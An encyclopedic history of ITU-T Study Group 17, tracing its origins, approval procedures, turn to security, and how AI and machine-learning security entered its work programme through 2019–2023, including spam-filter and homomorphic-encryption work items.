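# ITU-T Study Group 17 and how AI security entered its work programme

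## From data networks to security: SG17 before 2017

Study Group 17 (SG17) is the committee that writes security standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It is part of ITU-T, the agency's standardization sector. According to ITU's *Short history of Study Group 17*, it was responsible for 503 standards and 42 supplements on 1 December 2025, and over 250 of the standards dealt with security. Much of the rest concerns older subjects, because SG17 was formed in 2001 by merging a group on data networks with a group on software languages. Security became its main business over the next seven years. In 2018 artificial intelligence (AI) entered the texts that define SG17's areas of study, but AI security became an area of its own only in 2025–2026.

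### How ITU-T makes a standard

Governments belong to ITU as Member States. Companies and other organizations join ITU-T as Sector Members or Associates, and universities join as Academia. ITU (2025) addresses its notices of pending standards to these categories. Private members were already the majority in 2005, according to ITU's *1000 Recommendations Approved in Fast-Track*. ITU-T's standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

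Every four years or so, the members meet as the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), which sets up the study groups and gives each a mandate. Each assembly is labelled by year, so WTSA-04 is the 2004 assembly, and the time between two assemblies is called a study period. Between assemblies, the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) steers the work, and a permanent secretariat under a Director runs the procedures.

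A study group divides its field into Questions, which are standing areas of work, each with its own text and experts; Q4/17 is Question 4 of SG17. Under the rules of procedure from ITU (2022), a study group that wants a new Question must first agree by consensus that the purpose is clear, the need is real and the overlap with other work is small. Normally at least four members must also commit to support it, for example by sending contributions, supplying editors or hosting meetings. TSAG then reviews the text and either adopts it or sends it back. If the subject has policy or regulatory implications, the Director must also consult the Member States, who have two months to reply, and 70 per cent of the replies must be favourable. The study group may begin work before the approval process is complete, and it may propose deleting a Question that has drawn no contributions at three consecutive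 meetings. Because members must usually commit effort to a new Question, the list of Questions is a fair guide to what they cared about at a given date.

Work on a Question is divided into work items, each a single document that the experts have agreed to draft. According to ITU, each item's entry in ITU-T's online work programme records its status, approval route, target date and supporting members. A work item can result in a Recommendation, but also in a Technical Report or a Supplement. A Technical Report is an informative publication on a subject within a current Question. Under the earlier rules in ITU (2016), a study group can agree one by simple consensus or let one of its working parties do so. A Supplement accompanies a Recommendation but is not part of it and does not share its status. Technical Reports and Supplements make it easier to take up a subject on which members are not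 ready to set requirements.

Recommendations have two harder routes, and the standard X.509 illustrates the difference. X.509 specifies public-key certificates, the signed files a web browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. During the 2004 assembly, ITU reported that SG17 proposed to update X.509 and described the standard as the basis of all secure electronic transactions online. Suppose a company wants to add something to the certificate format under the 2022 rules. It sends a written contribution to the Question on directory services, which covers X.509. If the experts take up the idea, they open a work item, and an editor turns the contributions into a draft over several meetings.

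The change is technical, so by default it follows the alternative approval process. Once the study group or a working party finds the draft mature, it gives its "consent", and the Director posts the text for a four-week Last Call, during which Member States and Sector Members may comment. If nobody raises more than typographical errors, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. Otherwise, the chair can either have the experts resolve the comments and post the revised text for a three-week Additional Review, or send the draft straight to the next study group meeting. That meeting seeks unopposed agreement, but if it can't reach it, the text still passes unless two or more of the Member States present oppose it. These steps come from a working text of Recommendation A.8 that ITU (2023) circulated for discussion; the edition from ITU (2024) did not change the process.

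A government may object that the change has regulatory implications, for example because it affects who may lawfully issue certificates. Up to the Last Call, a member can ask in writing to move the draft to the traditional approval process, and if another member seconds the request, the study group decides. Under that process, the study group "determines" the draft instead of consenting to it. The Director announces the plan to seek approval at least three months before the next meeting and asks the Member States whether the group may consider the text there. Only they can reply, and at least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. If nobody replies, the group may go ahead. The text goes out in the official languages at least a month ahead. At the meeting, the delegations of the Member States decide, and approval must be unopposed. A delegation with doubts can attach a reservation,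 abstain, or ask for up to four more weeks to decide.

So one government can block a text on the traditional route, but it needs at least one ally to do so on the alternative route. Approved Recommendations have the same status either way. ITU's *Standards approval* says the alternative process takes two months on average, whereas approving and publishing a standard took about four years until the mid-1990s. ITU-T introduced the alternative process in 2001. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported that the first two standards to complete it, both on links between telephone exchanges and access networks, had a Last Call from 29 January to 28 February that year. By November 2005 more than a thousand other texts had gone through the process, and the vast majority of ITU-T standards now use it.

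### Two committees and a merger

SG17's older predecessor began in 1968, when the plenary assembly of the CCITT, the body that later became ITU-T, created a Joint Working Party on New Data Networks. The working party first studied digital leased lines and digital circuit-switched networks. In December 1972 the CCITT approved the working party's first eleven standards, which began the X-series. The working party became Study Group VII (later written 7) in the next study period. The group then took up packet switching, in which a network breaks data into blocks and forwards them one by one. The best-known result was X.25, the 1976 standard for connecting to a public packet network.

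The group grew quickly, from one Question in 1969–1972 to 34 in 1977–1980 and 48 in 1985–1988, according to the September 2008 version of ITU's *Short History of Study Group 17*. From the early 1980s it also spent much of its time on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a joint effort with the standards bodies ISO and IEC to define, layer by layer, how computers of different makes communicate. The 1988 collection of CCITT standards included 72 X-series texts on public data networks, 23 on OSI, nine on message handling and eight on the directory. The directory texts are the X.500 series, which specifies a shared electronic directory where systems can look up people and devices. X.509, the certificate standard that SG17 would later treat as a pillar of its security work, began as part of this series. By 2000 the OSI work had matured, and Study Group 7 was starting to expand its work on security.

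SG17's other predecessor had a narrower field. In 1972 the CCITT's group on telephone switching took on three Questions about languages for stored program control exchanges, which are telephone exchanges run by software. Its first texts, in 1976, outlined the Specification and Description Language (SDL), a notation for describing how a system behaves, and a language for operators to give commands to an exchange. A programming language, CHILL, followed. The assembly of October 1984 moved this work to a new Study Group X (later 10), which in the 1990s added Message Sequence Charts, diagrams of the messages that pass between parts of a system. Towards the end, the group was mostly aligning its languages with UML, the modelling notation that the software industry had come to prefer.

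TSAG decided to merge Study Groups 7 and 10 at its meeting of 19–23 March 2001, under authority from the 2000 assembly to restructure study groups between assemblies. The circular announcing the decision (ITU, 2001) named the new group "Data Networks and Telecommunication Software" and left every Question and Recommendation of both parents unchanged. The new group's number, 17, is the sum of its parents' numbers. The two chairs, Herbert Bertine of Lucent Technologies and Amardeo Sarma of Germany, became co-chairs. Light Reading's *ITU Creates New Study Group* (2001), published on the day of ITU's announcement, reported that the merger was meant to sharpen the focus on the technologies underlying security, networking and directories, and to create a "knowledge centre" for telecommunication software.

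The merger took effect on 17 September 2001, after Study Group 7 had held its last meeting in Bangalore and Study Group 10 its last in Geneva. The second circular, by ITU (2001), lists 27 Questions, of which only Q10/17, "Security services, mechanisms and protocols", has security in its title. Study Group 7 had studied it as Question 13. The press announcement had listed security first among the merger's gains, but the work programme still dealt overwhelmingly with networks, languages and testing.

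### Security becomes the main subject

SG17 had a coordinating role from its first day. It inherited three "lead study group" titles from its predecessors: for frame relay (a packet technique for linking a company's sites), for languages and description techniques, and for communication system security. The third turned out to matter most. According to ITU's *Communication System Security*, the rapporteur of Q10/17, the expert in charge of that Question, coordinated security work across ITU-T in 2001–2004. SG17 kept a catalogue of security Recommendations and a compendium of approved definitions, and asked the other study groups to report their security plans. It held a workshop in Seoul in May 2002, and the secretariat published a security manual in December 2003. From the outset, SG17 did not plan to develop cryptographic algorithms, register them (ISO already did that) or certify particular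 systems as secure. The experts developing a new technology remained responsible for fitting security solutions into it.

WTSA-04, held in Florianópolis, Brazil, in October 2004, shifted SG17's focus from data networks towards security. It renamed the group "Security, languages and telecommunication software" and made it lead study group on telecommunication security (ITU, 2004). SG17 lost its frame relay role, and most of the data-network standards, including X.25, went to Study Group 13, which was to handle next-generation networks. SG17 kept OSI, the directory and the languages, and took on the core security Recommendations, such as those on architecture and frameworks, together with the "overall coordination of security work" in ITU-T. Its Questions fell from 27 to 15.

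ITU's *Cybersecurity* (2004), a resolution passed at the same session, explains why the assembly wanted more security work. The delegates reasoned that the old telephone network had some built-in protection because of its hierarchical structure and management systems. Networks based on the Internet Protocol separate users from network equipment less cleanly, so joining the two kinds leaves both more open to intrusion unless they are designed carefully. Worms, viruses and break-ins were also increasing. The delegates noted the "vigorous activity" on security in SG17 and asked ITU-T to check its Recommendations for exploitable weaknesses, especially those on signalling and communications protocols. ITU reported from the meeting that they also gave study groups the task of developing technical measures against spam. SG17 probably lost the data networks as much because of the wish to gather network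 architecture in Study Group 13 as for any security reason, but the loss left security as its largest active subject.

SG17's existing standards took longer to reflect the shift to security. In September 2008 the group was responsible for 325 texts. The new series for telecommunication security, numbered from X.1000, held 34 of them, and an older security series from the OSI years, X.800 to X.849, held another 21. Together the two series made up about a sixth of the total. The next month WTSA-08, in Johannesburg, shortened the group's title to "Security". ITU's own history attributes the change to the "substantial set" of security Recommendations that SG17 had produced by then. That explanation is fair for the new work, but the title reflected the group's direction more than its full set of standards.

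### What a lead study group may do

WTSA-12 left SG17's role essentially unchanged, and WTSA-16, held in Hammamet, Tunisia, strengthened it. Under the 2016 mandate, reproduced in SG17's later report on the period (ITU, 2021), SG17 was the lead study group on security, identity management (how systems establish and exchange the identities of people and devices), and languages and description techniques.

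The rules adopted at the same assembly define the role of a lead study group. It studies the core Questions of its subject, maintains the overall framework, sets priorities, and coordinates and assigns studies across the other groups. When it assigns work, it must consult those groups and respect their mandates. It reports its progress to TSAG, which also advises on disputes the group cannot settle. It cannot veto another group's text, and other groups may also study its subject. For example, the 2016 mandate required SG17 to work on identity management for the Internet of things with Study Group 20, which handles that technology, "as per the mandate of each study group".

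Much of the role therefore consists of persuasion and record-keeping. SG17 maintains a roadmap of security standards from ITU-T and other organizations, including work in progress and gaps that still need a standard, and the security manual of 2003 has gone through several editions. In response to the 2004 cybersecurity resolution, SG17 also wrote guidance to help authors in every study group address security consistently in their drafts, and ITU lists this guidance among the lead group's activities.

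The 2016 mandate also lists the technologies whose security SG17 was to study: the Internet of things, smart grids, smartphones, software-defined networking, television over Internet Protocol, web services, social networks, cloud computing, big data analytics, mobile financial systems and telebiometrics (biometric identification over telecommunication networks). The list includes neither AI nor machine learning, though big data analytics is close to the latter. SG17's Questions, 12 at the start of the period and 14 by March 2018, were based on this mandate. However, its opening words make SG17 responsible for "building confidence and security" in the use of information and communication technologies generally, which was broad enough to cover AI. A study group can also revise a Question between assemblies with TSAG's review, so SG17 could take up AI without waiting for a new mandate.

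## 2017 to January 2019: AI reaches the Question texts and a workshop

SG17 entered the 2017–2020 study period with its twelve existing Questions, which it had put to WTSA-16 in a document that ITU issued in June 2016. At its first meeting, in March 2017, it grouped them into four working parties instead of five, as its new chair, Heung Youl Youm of South Korea, had proposed, according to *ITU-T SG17（セキュリティ）第1回会合報告* by Wataru Senga and Yutaka Miyake (2017). Both worked for the Japanese telecommunications group KDDI, and Miyake was a vice-chair of SG17. At the same meeting, members proposed Q13/17, on the security of connected vehicles and roads, and in September they agreed on Q14/17.

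| Question | Subject | Working party | Change by January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1/17 | Security coordination | None | |
| Q2/17 | Security architecture and framework | 1 | New text, January 2019 |
| Q3/17 | Information security management | 1 | |
| Q4/17 | Cybersecurity | 2 | New text, September 2018 |
| Q5/17 | Countering spam by technical means | 2 | New text, September 2018 |
| Q6/17 | Telecommunication services and networks | 1 | New text, September 2018 |
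| Q7/17 | Secure application services | 3 | |
| Q8/17 | Cloud computing security | 3 | New text, September 2018 |
| Q9/17 | Telebiometrics | 4 | |
| Q10/17 | Identity management | 4 | |
| Q11/17 | Generic technologies (directory, public-key infrastructure and others) | 4 | |
| Q12/17 | Formal languages for software and testing | 3 | |
| Q13/17 | Intelligent transport systems | 1 | Added in 2017 |
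| Q14/17 | Distributed ledger technologies | 2 (from 2018) | Added in 2017 |

### The review of SG17's structure

South Korea proposed Q14/17 to cover distributed ledgers, which are databases, such as blockchains, that many parties share without a central administrator. Delegates argued for days over whether the subject needed its own Question, according to Senga and Miyake (2017), in *ITU-T SG17（セキュリティ）第2回会合報告*. They agreed to propose one to TSAG on condition that SG17 begin a review of its structure. Several countries thought the group already had too many Questions. The Questions meet in parallel, and most countries send only one or a few people, who therefore miss sessions they care about. The subjects also overlapped, so Questions often had to hold joint sessions. That meeting had 204 sessions, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2017), and the next one had 249.

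SG17 gave the review to a correspondence group on the "transformation of security studies", or CG-XSS, which was to reach some conclusions by email before the March 2018 meeting. The work took much longer. By September 2018 the group had prepared new texts for four Questions, ideas for a different long-term structure, and a procedure called incubation. It was still working in January 2019.

Incubation was meant to let SG17 take up fast-moving subjects without first settling where they belonged. SG17 tried it at its August–September 2018 meeting with proposals on secure quantum communication. The full study group discussed the proposals in two special plenary sessions (ITU, *Executive Summary*, 2018). SG17 then accepted two work items under Q4/17, one on quantum key distribution, which uses quantum signals to share encryption keys, and the other on random number generators that use quantum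 noise. The new text of Q4/17 made its experts responsible for coordinating incubation with the other Questions.

So a new subject could start in Q4/17 while members decided whether it deserved its own Question. At the same meeting, they sent TSAG a letter about a new Question on quantum communication (ITU, 2018). In January 2019 they opened a work item to describe the incubation mechanism "and ways to improve it".

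### Why AI came up in 2018

Other parts of ITU-T took up machine learning before SG17 did. Study Group 13, which handles future networks, set up a temporary group on the subject in November 2017, according to StandICT.eu's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*. SG17 had shown interest by the end of March 2018. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2018) of that month's meeting announced a "Workshop on Machine Learning and Cybersecurity" for February 2019. The outside requests that followed therefore added support for a subject SG17 was already considering.

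One prompt for SG17 to raise the security of AI was a list of eleven "hot topics" that TSAG sent out after its March 2018 meeting. AI was not one of the eleven and came up only within a topic on network automation, which TSAG assigned to Study Group 13 and which included the benchmarking and certification of AI techniques. TSAG assigned SG17 the topic "Security, Privacy and Trust", which covered botnets, quantum computing, blockchain and several other matters, but not AI.

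On 9 May 2018, chief technology officers directly asked SG17 to give priority to the standards needed for security, privacy and trust "in the presence of AI and ML" (machine learning). They made the request at a meeting with ITU-T's secretariat in California, hosted by the security company Symantec. According to ITU's *TSB Director's North-American CTO Consultation Meeting* (2018), the ten participating organizations included Apple, Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia, and the chair of SG17 also attended. The executives saw a clear use for AI in defence, because security data had grown far beyond what analysts could handle. But they warned that developers were building AI applications for efficiency without always considering new vulnerabilities. For example, a threat detector might classify an attack as harmless, or an authentication system might identify the wrong person. If AI was to become part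 of security defences, industry would have to study how attackers could subvert it.

Study Group 16, the multimedia group, had meanwhile sent SG17 two liaison statements, one announcing a new Question on AI for multimedia applications and the other a focus group on AI for health. SG17 treated both as opportunities to discuss security. In its reply, approved in September 2018 and recirculated as ITU's *LS reply on AI (Artificial Intelligence)/ML (Machine Learning) and security* (2019), SG17 invited Study Group 16 to the planned workshop and offered the expertise of Q7/17 on applications and data analytics. It also attached a contribution by Symantec to the structural review, which covered both AI for security and security for AI.

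The executives' request probably had the most influence. SG17 cited it when explaining its priorities to TSAG, and the workshop's organizers later reused whole passages of the communiqué in their announcement. Symantec played an unusually large part. It hosted the May meeting, raised AI with CG-XSS and later supplied the workshop's keynote speaker.

### AI among the "Next Big Things"

SG17 discussed AI at its August–September 2018 meeting, in a tutorial and in a 45-minute special session recorded in ITU's *Report of Special session on AI/ML for security* (2018). On 18 September it replied to TSAG on the eleven hot topics, pointing out the security side of most of them. ITU (2018) circulated the reply for TSAG's December meeting. On augmented and virtual reality, SG17 said that most such services would run on AI, that an attack on the AI could do serious damage, and that TSAG had not listed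 "the underlying AI/ML topic".

SG17 then added its own list of thirteen candidates for "Next Big Things", with AI first, ahead of quantum-safe communication, "digital humanities" and robotics. The numbering is weak evidence of priority, since SG17 called the list preliminary and put 5G security tenth, after listing it first among its own hot topics in March. The covering letter is better evidence, because in it SG17 told TSAG that it was giving priority, through incubation, to AI, application security and quantum-safe cryptography. The last two came from a second meeting of technology officers, held in Durban on 9 September. SG17's meeting had ended two days earlier, so its management team must have added the reference to Durban when it approved the letter by correspondence.

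The entry on AI divided the subject into four "dimensions":

- security for AI
- AI in support of security solutions
- AI in support of cyberattacks
- AI that does "not break Security Conditions"

SG17 did not explain the last of these. It most likely meant that an AI system should not weaken the protections of the network or service around it. That would differ from security for AI, because an AI system can weaken those protections without being attacked. For example, an authentication system might confuse two users even if nobody has tampered with it. SG17 also wanted to consider privacy throughout, and predicted that AI could become "the backbone of the entire security and privacy defense line". The entry is loosely written and proposes no standard, but it contains the main distinctions that SG17 later used.

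### What the new Q4/17 asked

The new text for Q4/17, the Question on cybersecurity, was much narrower. ITU's *Question 4/17* says in its introduction that industries are applying AI and machine learning more widely than ever, and that the two techniques are expected to improve the quality and efficiency of work against attacks. One study item is how they can help to "quickly identify and analyze new threats and vulnerabilities", and a matching task is to specify how to use them for this purpose.

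Q4/17 thus treated AI only as a tool for defenders. The text did not cover how to protect a model or its training data, or how attackers might use AI, although SG17 had named both subjects to TSAG in the same month. This was probably because Q4/17 already dealt with detecting attacks and exchanging information about them, and machine learning was an obvious addition to that work.

The new text had thirteen study items and twelve tasks, up from nine and eight in the version for WTSA-16. AI was one of several additions. The others concerned threat intelligence, a general framework for managing cybersecurity risks, and emerging subjects, including incubation. The revision as a whole was under discussion before the technology officers met. Russia had submitted a contribution entitled *Support for a revised Question on CyberSecurity (Q4/17)* on 7 March 2018.

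None of the twelve Question texts that SG17 submitted to WTSA-16 mentions AI or machine learning. The closest wording is in Q7/17, which refers to secure data analytics services and services that detect malware by studying its behaviour. The earliest known mention of AI in a revision of these Questions is in the September 2018 text of Q4/17. SG17 revised Q5/17, Q6/17 and Q8/17 at the same meeting, and those texts may also mention AI. Q13/17 and Q14/17 date from 2017. Neither was about AI, but a passing reference to it in either would be earlier.

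### The workshop of 21 January 2019

SG17 held its workshop on AI, machine learning and security in Geneva the day before its next meeting. It drew 71 participants from 17 countries, including those who joined remotely, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2019). Attendance was lower than at SG17's 2017 workshop on vehicle security, which had 95 participants, and its 2018 workshops on 5G and ransomware, which had 125 and 105.

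Youm told the participants that the workshop responded in particular to industry's growing demand for AI that would make security analysts more effective. It would also examine the security and privacy risks of AI applications. His original proposal, which ITU (2019) later recirculated, had given these two topics fairly equal weight. The planned sessions covered current developments, use cases and requirements, and the aims included defining the security and trust of AI and finding out how attackers could use AI.

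The final programme published by ITU leaned towards AI as a defensive tool. Two 100-minute sessions covered the use of AI for security, and a one-hour session covered threats to AI applications and risks from them. After a keynote by Andrew Gardner of Symantec, the speakers in the first session came from the equipment makers ZTE and Ericsson, the Japanese research institute NICT, SK Telecom and IBM. Their subjects included automated security operations, customer privacy and defence against advanced persistent threats, which are long, targeted intrusions. The afternoon session included speakers from Alibaba on financial risk, China Unicom on 5G and Vodafone Egypt on mobile networks.

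The session on risks had three speakers. Vanessa Bracamonte of KDDI spoke on transparent and trustworthy machine learning, and Antonio Kung of the French company Trialog spoke on how AI affects the life cycle of systems. Yanhui Wang of 360 Technology spoke on detecting online fraud with AI, a topic that fit the other sessions equally well.

Each session ended with suggestions to SG17, collected in ITU (2019). The most concrete were about defence. The first session concluded that machine learning could help find unknown malware and recognize the internet addresses that malware generates to reach its controllers. It advised SG17 to start a work item on defence against unknown threats and to consider standard metrics for automated security operations.

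Participants in the session on risks wanted to define basic concepts before setting requirements. They proposed a scale for the autonomy of AI systems, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, and common formats for training, testing and comparing classifiers. They also asked for guidelines on evaluating transparency, and complained that discussions of AI focused too much on developers and too little on users. These proposals were useful groundwork, but they dealt more with describing and evaluating AI than with protecting it from attack.

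The closing panel sorted the subject into three areas. "Security by AI" means using AI to protect other systems, such as by detecting fraud on a telephone network. "Security of AI" means protecting AI systems, for instance against an attacker who manipulates a threat detector so that it lets malware through. "Security from AI" concerns the risks that AI creates for others, such as automated spear phishing, in which software writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim. The scheme is simpler than the four dimensions of September 2018 because AI-supported attacks and AI that breaks security conditions both fit under security from AI.

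The panel then advised SG17 to begin with terminology, look for gaps in existing standards and draw up a roadmap. It also advised SG17 not to duplicate the work of other bodies, above all ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC, whose representative sat on the panel. The panel considered AI security so broad that it recommended a "distributed approach" within SG17, in which several Questions would study the subject and Q2/17, on security architecture, would be responsible for the overall framework.

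This advice made practical sense, because an expert on 5G or on spam knows the attacks in that field, and a separate group on AI would have had to work with almost every other Question. It also suited a study group trying to simplify its structure after the dispute over Q14/17. But the approach left nobody in charge of the security of AI itself. Experts working on a Question about spam will naturally consider what AI can do against spam, and may never consider how to protect the model that does the filtering.

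### The January 2019 meeting

SG17 followed the advice quickly. Its meeting of 22–30 January held a special session on the workshop's results, and on 29 January the chair of a special session submitted ITU's *Feedbacks on how to progress AI/ML security in each Question* (2019). The title matches the distributed approach. SG17 also revised Q2/17 and informed TSAG. According to ITU's summary of the meeting, the revision was meant "to highlight new working areas on foundations on AI/ML for ICT security". "AI/ML for ICT security" suggests using AI to protect information and communication technology (ICT), but the workshop had wanted Q2/17 to provide a security framework for AI. The word "foundations" is broad enough to cover both.

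The work programme didn't change in the same way. None of the meeting's thirteen new work items names AI. Three concern quantum key distribution, two concern 5G, two concern cloud services, and two concern incubation and the transformation of SG17. The other four cover cyber insurance, malware analysis, the removal of identifying details from data, and cryptography for internet television. The lists from the three previous meetings contain no item on AI either, though some items were on related subjects, such as one from March 2018 on detecting misbehaving vehicles through big data analysis. The first work item devoted to AI, TR.cs-ml, came only after this meeting.

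By contrast, SG17 had opened seven work items on distributed ledgers at the meeting where it agreed on Q14/17. The difference was largely in what members were ready to draft, and most written contributions came from two countries, according to ITU's summaries of the four meetings.

| Meeting | All contributions | China | South Korea | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2017 | 106 | 37 | 31 | 66%, with two joint texts |
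| March 2018 | 113 | 42 | 32 | 65% |
| August–September 2018 | 144 | 55 | 33 | 61% |
| January 2019 | 118 | 49 | 41 | 76% |

In January 2019 members from the Americas sent 12 contributions, those from Europe 9 and those from Japan 7. Contributions carry no vote, and a minor correction counts as much as a proposal for a new standard. Still, companies and institutes from China and South Korea supplied most of the text from which SG17 built its standards, so little could advance without their interest. They showed some interest in AI, giving six of the thirteen talks in the workshop's three main sessions. But the request to put AI on the agenda had come mainly from Symantec and the other companies at the California meeting. Their request was enough to get AI into two Question texts and a workshop, while SG17 continued to draft standards on 5G, cloud services and quantum keys.

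## September 2019 to 2023: the first work items, spread across Questions

SG17's first drafts on AI came from China and South Korea, the two countries that already supplied most of its text. In August 2019, China Unicom, a large Chinese telephone company, proposed a draft on filtering spam. A Korean group led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's software company, followed in March 2020 with one on computing with encrypted data. The drafts had different editors and began in different Questions, consistent with the workshop's advice to distribute the work.

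### Filtering spam with machine learning

China Unicom submitted *Proposal for a new work item X.cs-ml* to Q5/17, the Question on spam, on 14 August 2019 (ITU, 2019). The "X." meant that the company wanted a Recommendation. At the meeting two weeks later, the rapporteur of Q5/17 resubmitted the proposal as a plan for a Technical Report, TR.cs-ml, and the experts had revised this version eight times by 18 September. SG17 accepted it as one of 26 new work items, according to ITU.

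TR.cs-ml was very probably SG17's first work item on machine learning. SG17 opened none at its meetings from September 2017 to January 2019. At its March 2017 meeting it opened only seven items, and at least four were about other subjects: advertising spam, personal data in the Internet of things, software-defined networking and authentication. SG17 had developed 100 new Recommendations by January 2022. Its report to the next assembly covers the whole period, and none of the Recommendations described there is about AI.

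By September 2021 the item had changed form again and become a Supplement to X.1231, an existing standard on countering spam, according to the work programme entry *Supplement to X.1231* (ITU, 2019). China Unicom submitted the final draft on 10 August 2022, SG17 agreed it on 2 September, and ITU posted it on 1 November as Supplement 37.

The Supplement has 18 pages. It introduces machine learning, describes common kinds of spam, and then specifies the components of a filtering system and the workflows for recognizing and managing spam, according to the scope statement of ITU's *Supplement on countering spam based on machine learning* (2022). A related standard on picture and video messages, ITU's *Guidelines for countering multimedia messaging service spam* (2022), has a similar plan and names seven modules. Supplement 37 probably divides the work in much the same way. Judging by their names,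 the modules would handle a message as follows:

1. A monitor watches the traffic, and an acquisition module collects the messages to examine.
2. A preprocessing module puts each message into a form that the filter can use.
3. A recognition module decides whether the message is spam.
4. A verification module checks the decision.
5. A disposal module acts on it, for example by blocking the message.

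The seventh module manages the system. Machine learning mainly changes the third step. A program learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate and then scores each new message, whereas engineers would otherwise write rules, such as one that blocks every message containing a certain link. An operator might block everything that scores above 0.9 and have staff check messages that score between 0.6 and 0.9. The staff's verdicts can serve as new training examples, so the filter can adapt when spammers change their wording.

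Spammers can also exploit that feedback. If the operator lets customers report mistakes, a spammer with many accounts can report spam as legitimate until the filter starts to let it through. The table of contents of Supplement 37 has no heading on attacks against the model, though the text may mention them in passing. The supplement is about what machine learning can do for a spam team, which in the workshop's terms is security by AI rather than security of AI.

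### Computing on encrypted data

The Korean proposal dealt with data for machine learning. Organizations often get better models by pooling their data, but hospitals and banks can't freely share personal records. According to ITU's *Proposal for new work item* (2020), the editors came from Samsung SDS, the research centre IMDARC and the Korean state research institute ETRI. They planned a Recommendation by September 2021. SG17 registered the item in March 2020, but ITU's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)* (2023) dates its agreement to 8 September 2023, by which time it had become a Technical Report, TR.sgfdm.

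Ordinary encryption protects data while a computer stores or sends them, but the computer normally has to decrypt the data to compute with them. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on the encrypted values, and whoever holds the key decrypts only the answer, which matches the result of the same computation on the original data.

For example, two hospitals could use the Paillier method, which ITU's *FHE-based data collaboration in machine learning* (2023) mentions as a way to add encrypted numbers, to find out how many patients they have in total with a rare disease. Hospital A has 3 and hospital B has 4, and neither wants the cloud company that adds the figures to see them.

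The public key is 15, and the secret is its factors, 3 and 5. To encrypt a number m, a hospital picks a random number r that shares no factor with 15, calculates (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵, divides by 225 (15²) and keeps the remainder.

- Hospital A picks r = 2, calculates 46 × 2¹⁵ and gets the remainder 53.
- Hospital B picks r = 4, calculates 61 × 4¹⁵ and gets the remainder 214.
- The cloud company multiplies 53 by 214, which gives 11,342, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 225. That is 92.

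The company has added the two figures without seeing either of them. To read the total, the hospitals raise 92 to the fourth power, divide by 225 and again keep the remainder, 196. They subtract 1 and divide by 15, which gives 13. Then they multiply by 4 to get 52, divide by 15 and keep the remainder, which gives the total of 7.

Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the originals because (1 + 15 × 3) × (1 + 15 × 4) equals 1 + 15 × 7 + 225 × 12. The last term doesn't affect the remainder after division by 225, so only the sum, 7, is left. The fourth power cancels the random factors, and the final multiplication by 4 undoes the effect of that power on the sum. The exponent is 4 because that is the smallest number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1, where 3 and 5 are the secret factors. Anyone can factor 15, so real keys use prime numbers with hundreds of digits.

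Paillier encryption is enough for totals, but not for most machine learning. A model that predicts cancer risk might multiply each genetic marker by a weight and add up the results. If the patient's markers and the company's weights are both secret, the server has to multiply one encrypted number by another, which Paillier encryption doesn't allow. RSA, another common method, allows multiplication but not addition. Later methods allow both, but only a limited number of times, because each operation adds "noise" to the encrypted value and too much noise makes it unreadable. The cryptographer Craig Gentry solved this with a step called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise so that the computation can continue. The result is fully homomorphic encryption, which can in principle carry out any computation.

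TR.sgfdm describes how several organizations can use it together. In the hospital example, anyone with the secret key could decrypt each hospital's figure as well as the total. The report's workflow avoids this by splitting the key:

1. The organizations that supply data (the "input parties") run a protocol that gives them one shared public key and gives each its own part of the secret key.
2. Each encrypts its data with the public key.
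3. Each sends the encrypted data to the "computing party", such as a cloud company.
4. The computing party trains a model on the encrypted data, or runs an existing one.
5. It returns the encrypted result to every input party.
6. Each input party partly decrypts the result with its own part of the secret key.
7. Each sends its partial decryption to the "output party", which may be one of them.
8. The output party combines the parts and reads the result.

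The same steps work if one input is a patient's genome and the other is a company's model. The patient gets a prediction without revealing the genome, and the company doesn't reveal the model's parameters.

### What TR.sgfdm requires

TR.sgfdm is a Technical Report, so it sets no binding requirements. It describes two properties that a secure system should have. "Input data protection" means that only the party that supplied the data can see them or the intermediate results. Fully homomorphic encryption provides this. "Output data protection" means that the published result doesn't reveal the data. This requires other techniques, and the report mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise, as an example.

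The hospitals show why the second property matters. When hospital A learns that the total is 7, it can subtract its own 3 and learn that hospital B has 4 patients. Better encryption would not help, because the total itself reveals this. With a hundred hospitals, the total would reveal much less about any one of them.

The finished report covers less than the proposal. In 2020 the editors wanted to define encryption schemes and include tables of recommended parameters, which engineers need to choose a secure key size. In the final text, ITU puts the schemes out of scope and only lists software libraries that support them. Yet according to the report, engineers hesitate to adopt the technique because they lack cryptographic knowledge. Its case studies are mostly trials and competitions, including a United Nations laboratory where national statistics offices test the sharing of sensitive data.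 This suggests that the technique was still some way from routine use, which may be why SG17 settled for an informative text.

TR.sgfdm concerns the security of AI, since it covers training data, users' queries and model parameters. It only keeps them secret, so a dishonest hospital could still contribute false records to spoil the model. Encryption would make those records harder to find because nobody else could inspect them.

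### Fewer Questions, and a new one for emerging technologies

While members were drafting these texts, SG17 finished the structural review prompted by the dispute over distributed ledgers. At its August–September 2020 meeting, it agreed on twelve Questions to replace the existing fourteen. It had planned for WTSA-20 to approve them that year, but the pandemic delayed the assembly until March 2022. TSAG therefore endorsed the new Questions in January 2021, and they took effect on 18 January.

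SG17 merged spam (Q5/17) into cybersecurity (Q4/17), telebiometrics (Q9/17) into identity management (Q10/17), and formal languages (Q12/17) into directories and certificates (Q11/17). The other Questions kept their numbers, which left gaps in the list. SG17 also added one Question, Q15/17, called "Security for/by emerging technologies including quantum-based security".

Q15/17 took over incubation from Q4/17, along with the quantum communication work that had tested the procedure. New subjects could now start in a Question meant for them instead of going to the cybersecurity experts. The words "for/by" also allowed work on both the security of AI and security by AI. The first two Recommendations that ITU credits to Q15/17 are on keys for quantum networks and on secure multi-party computation, another way for organizations to compute jointly on private data.

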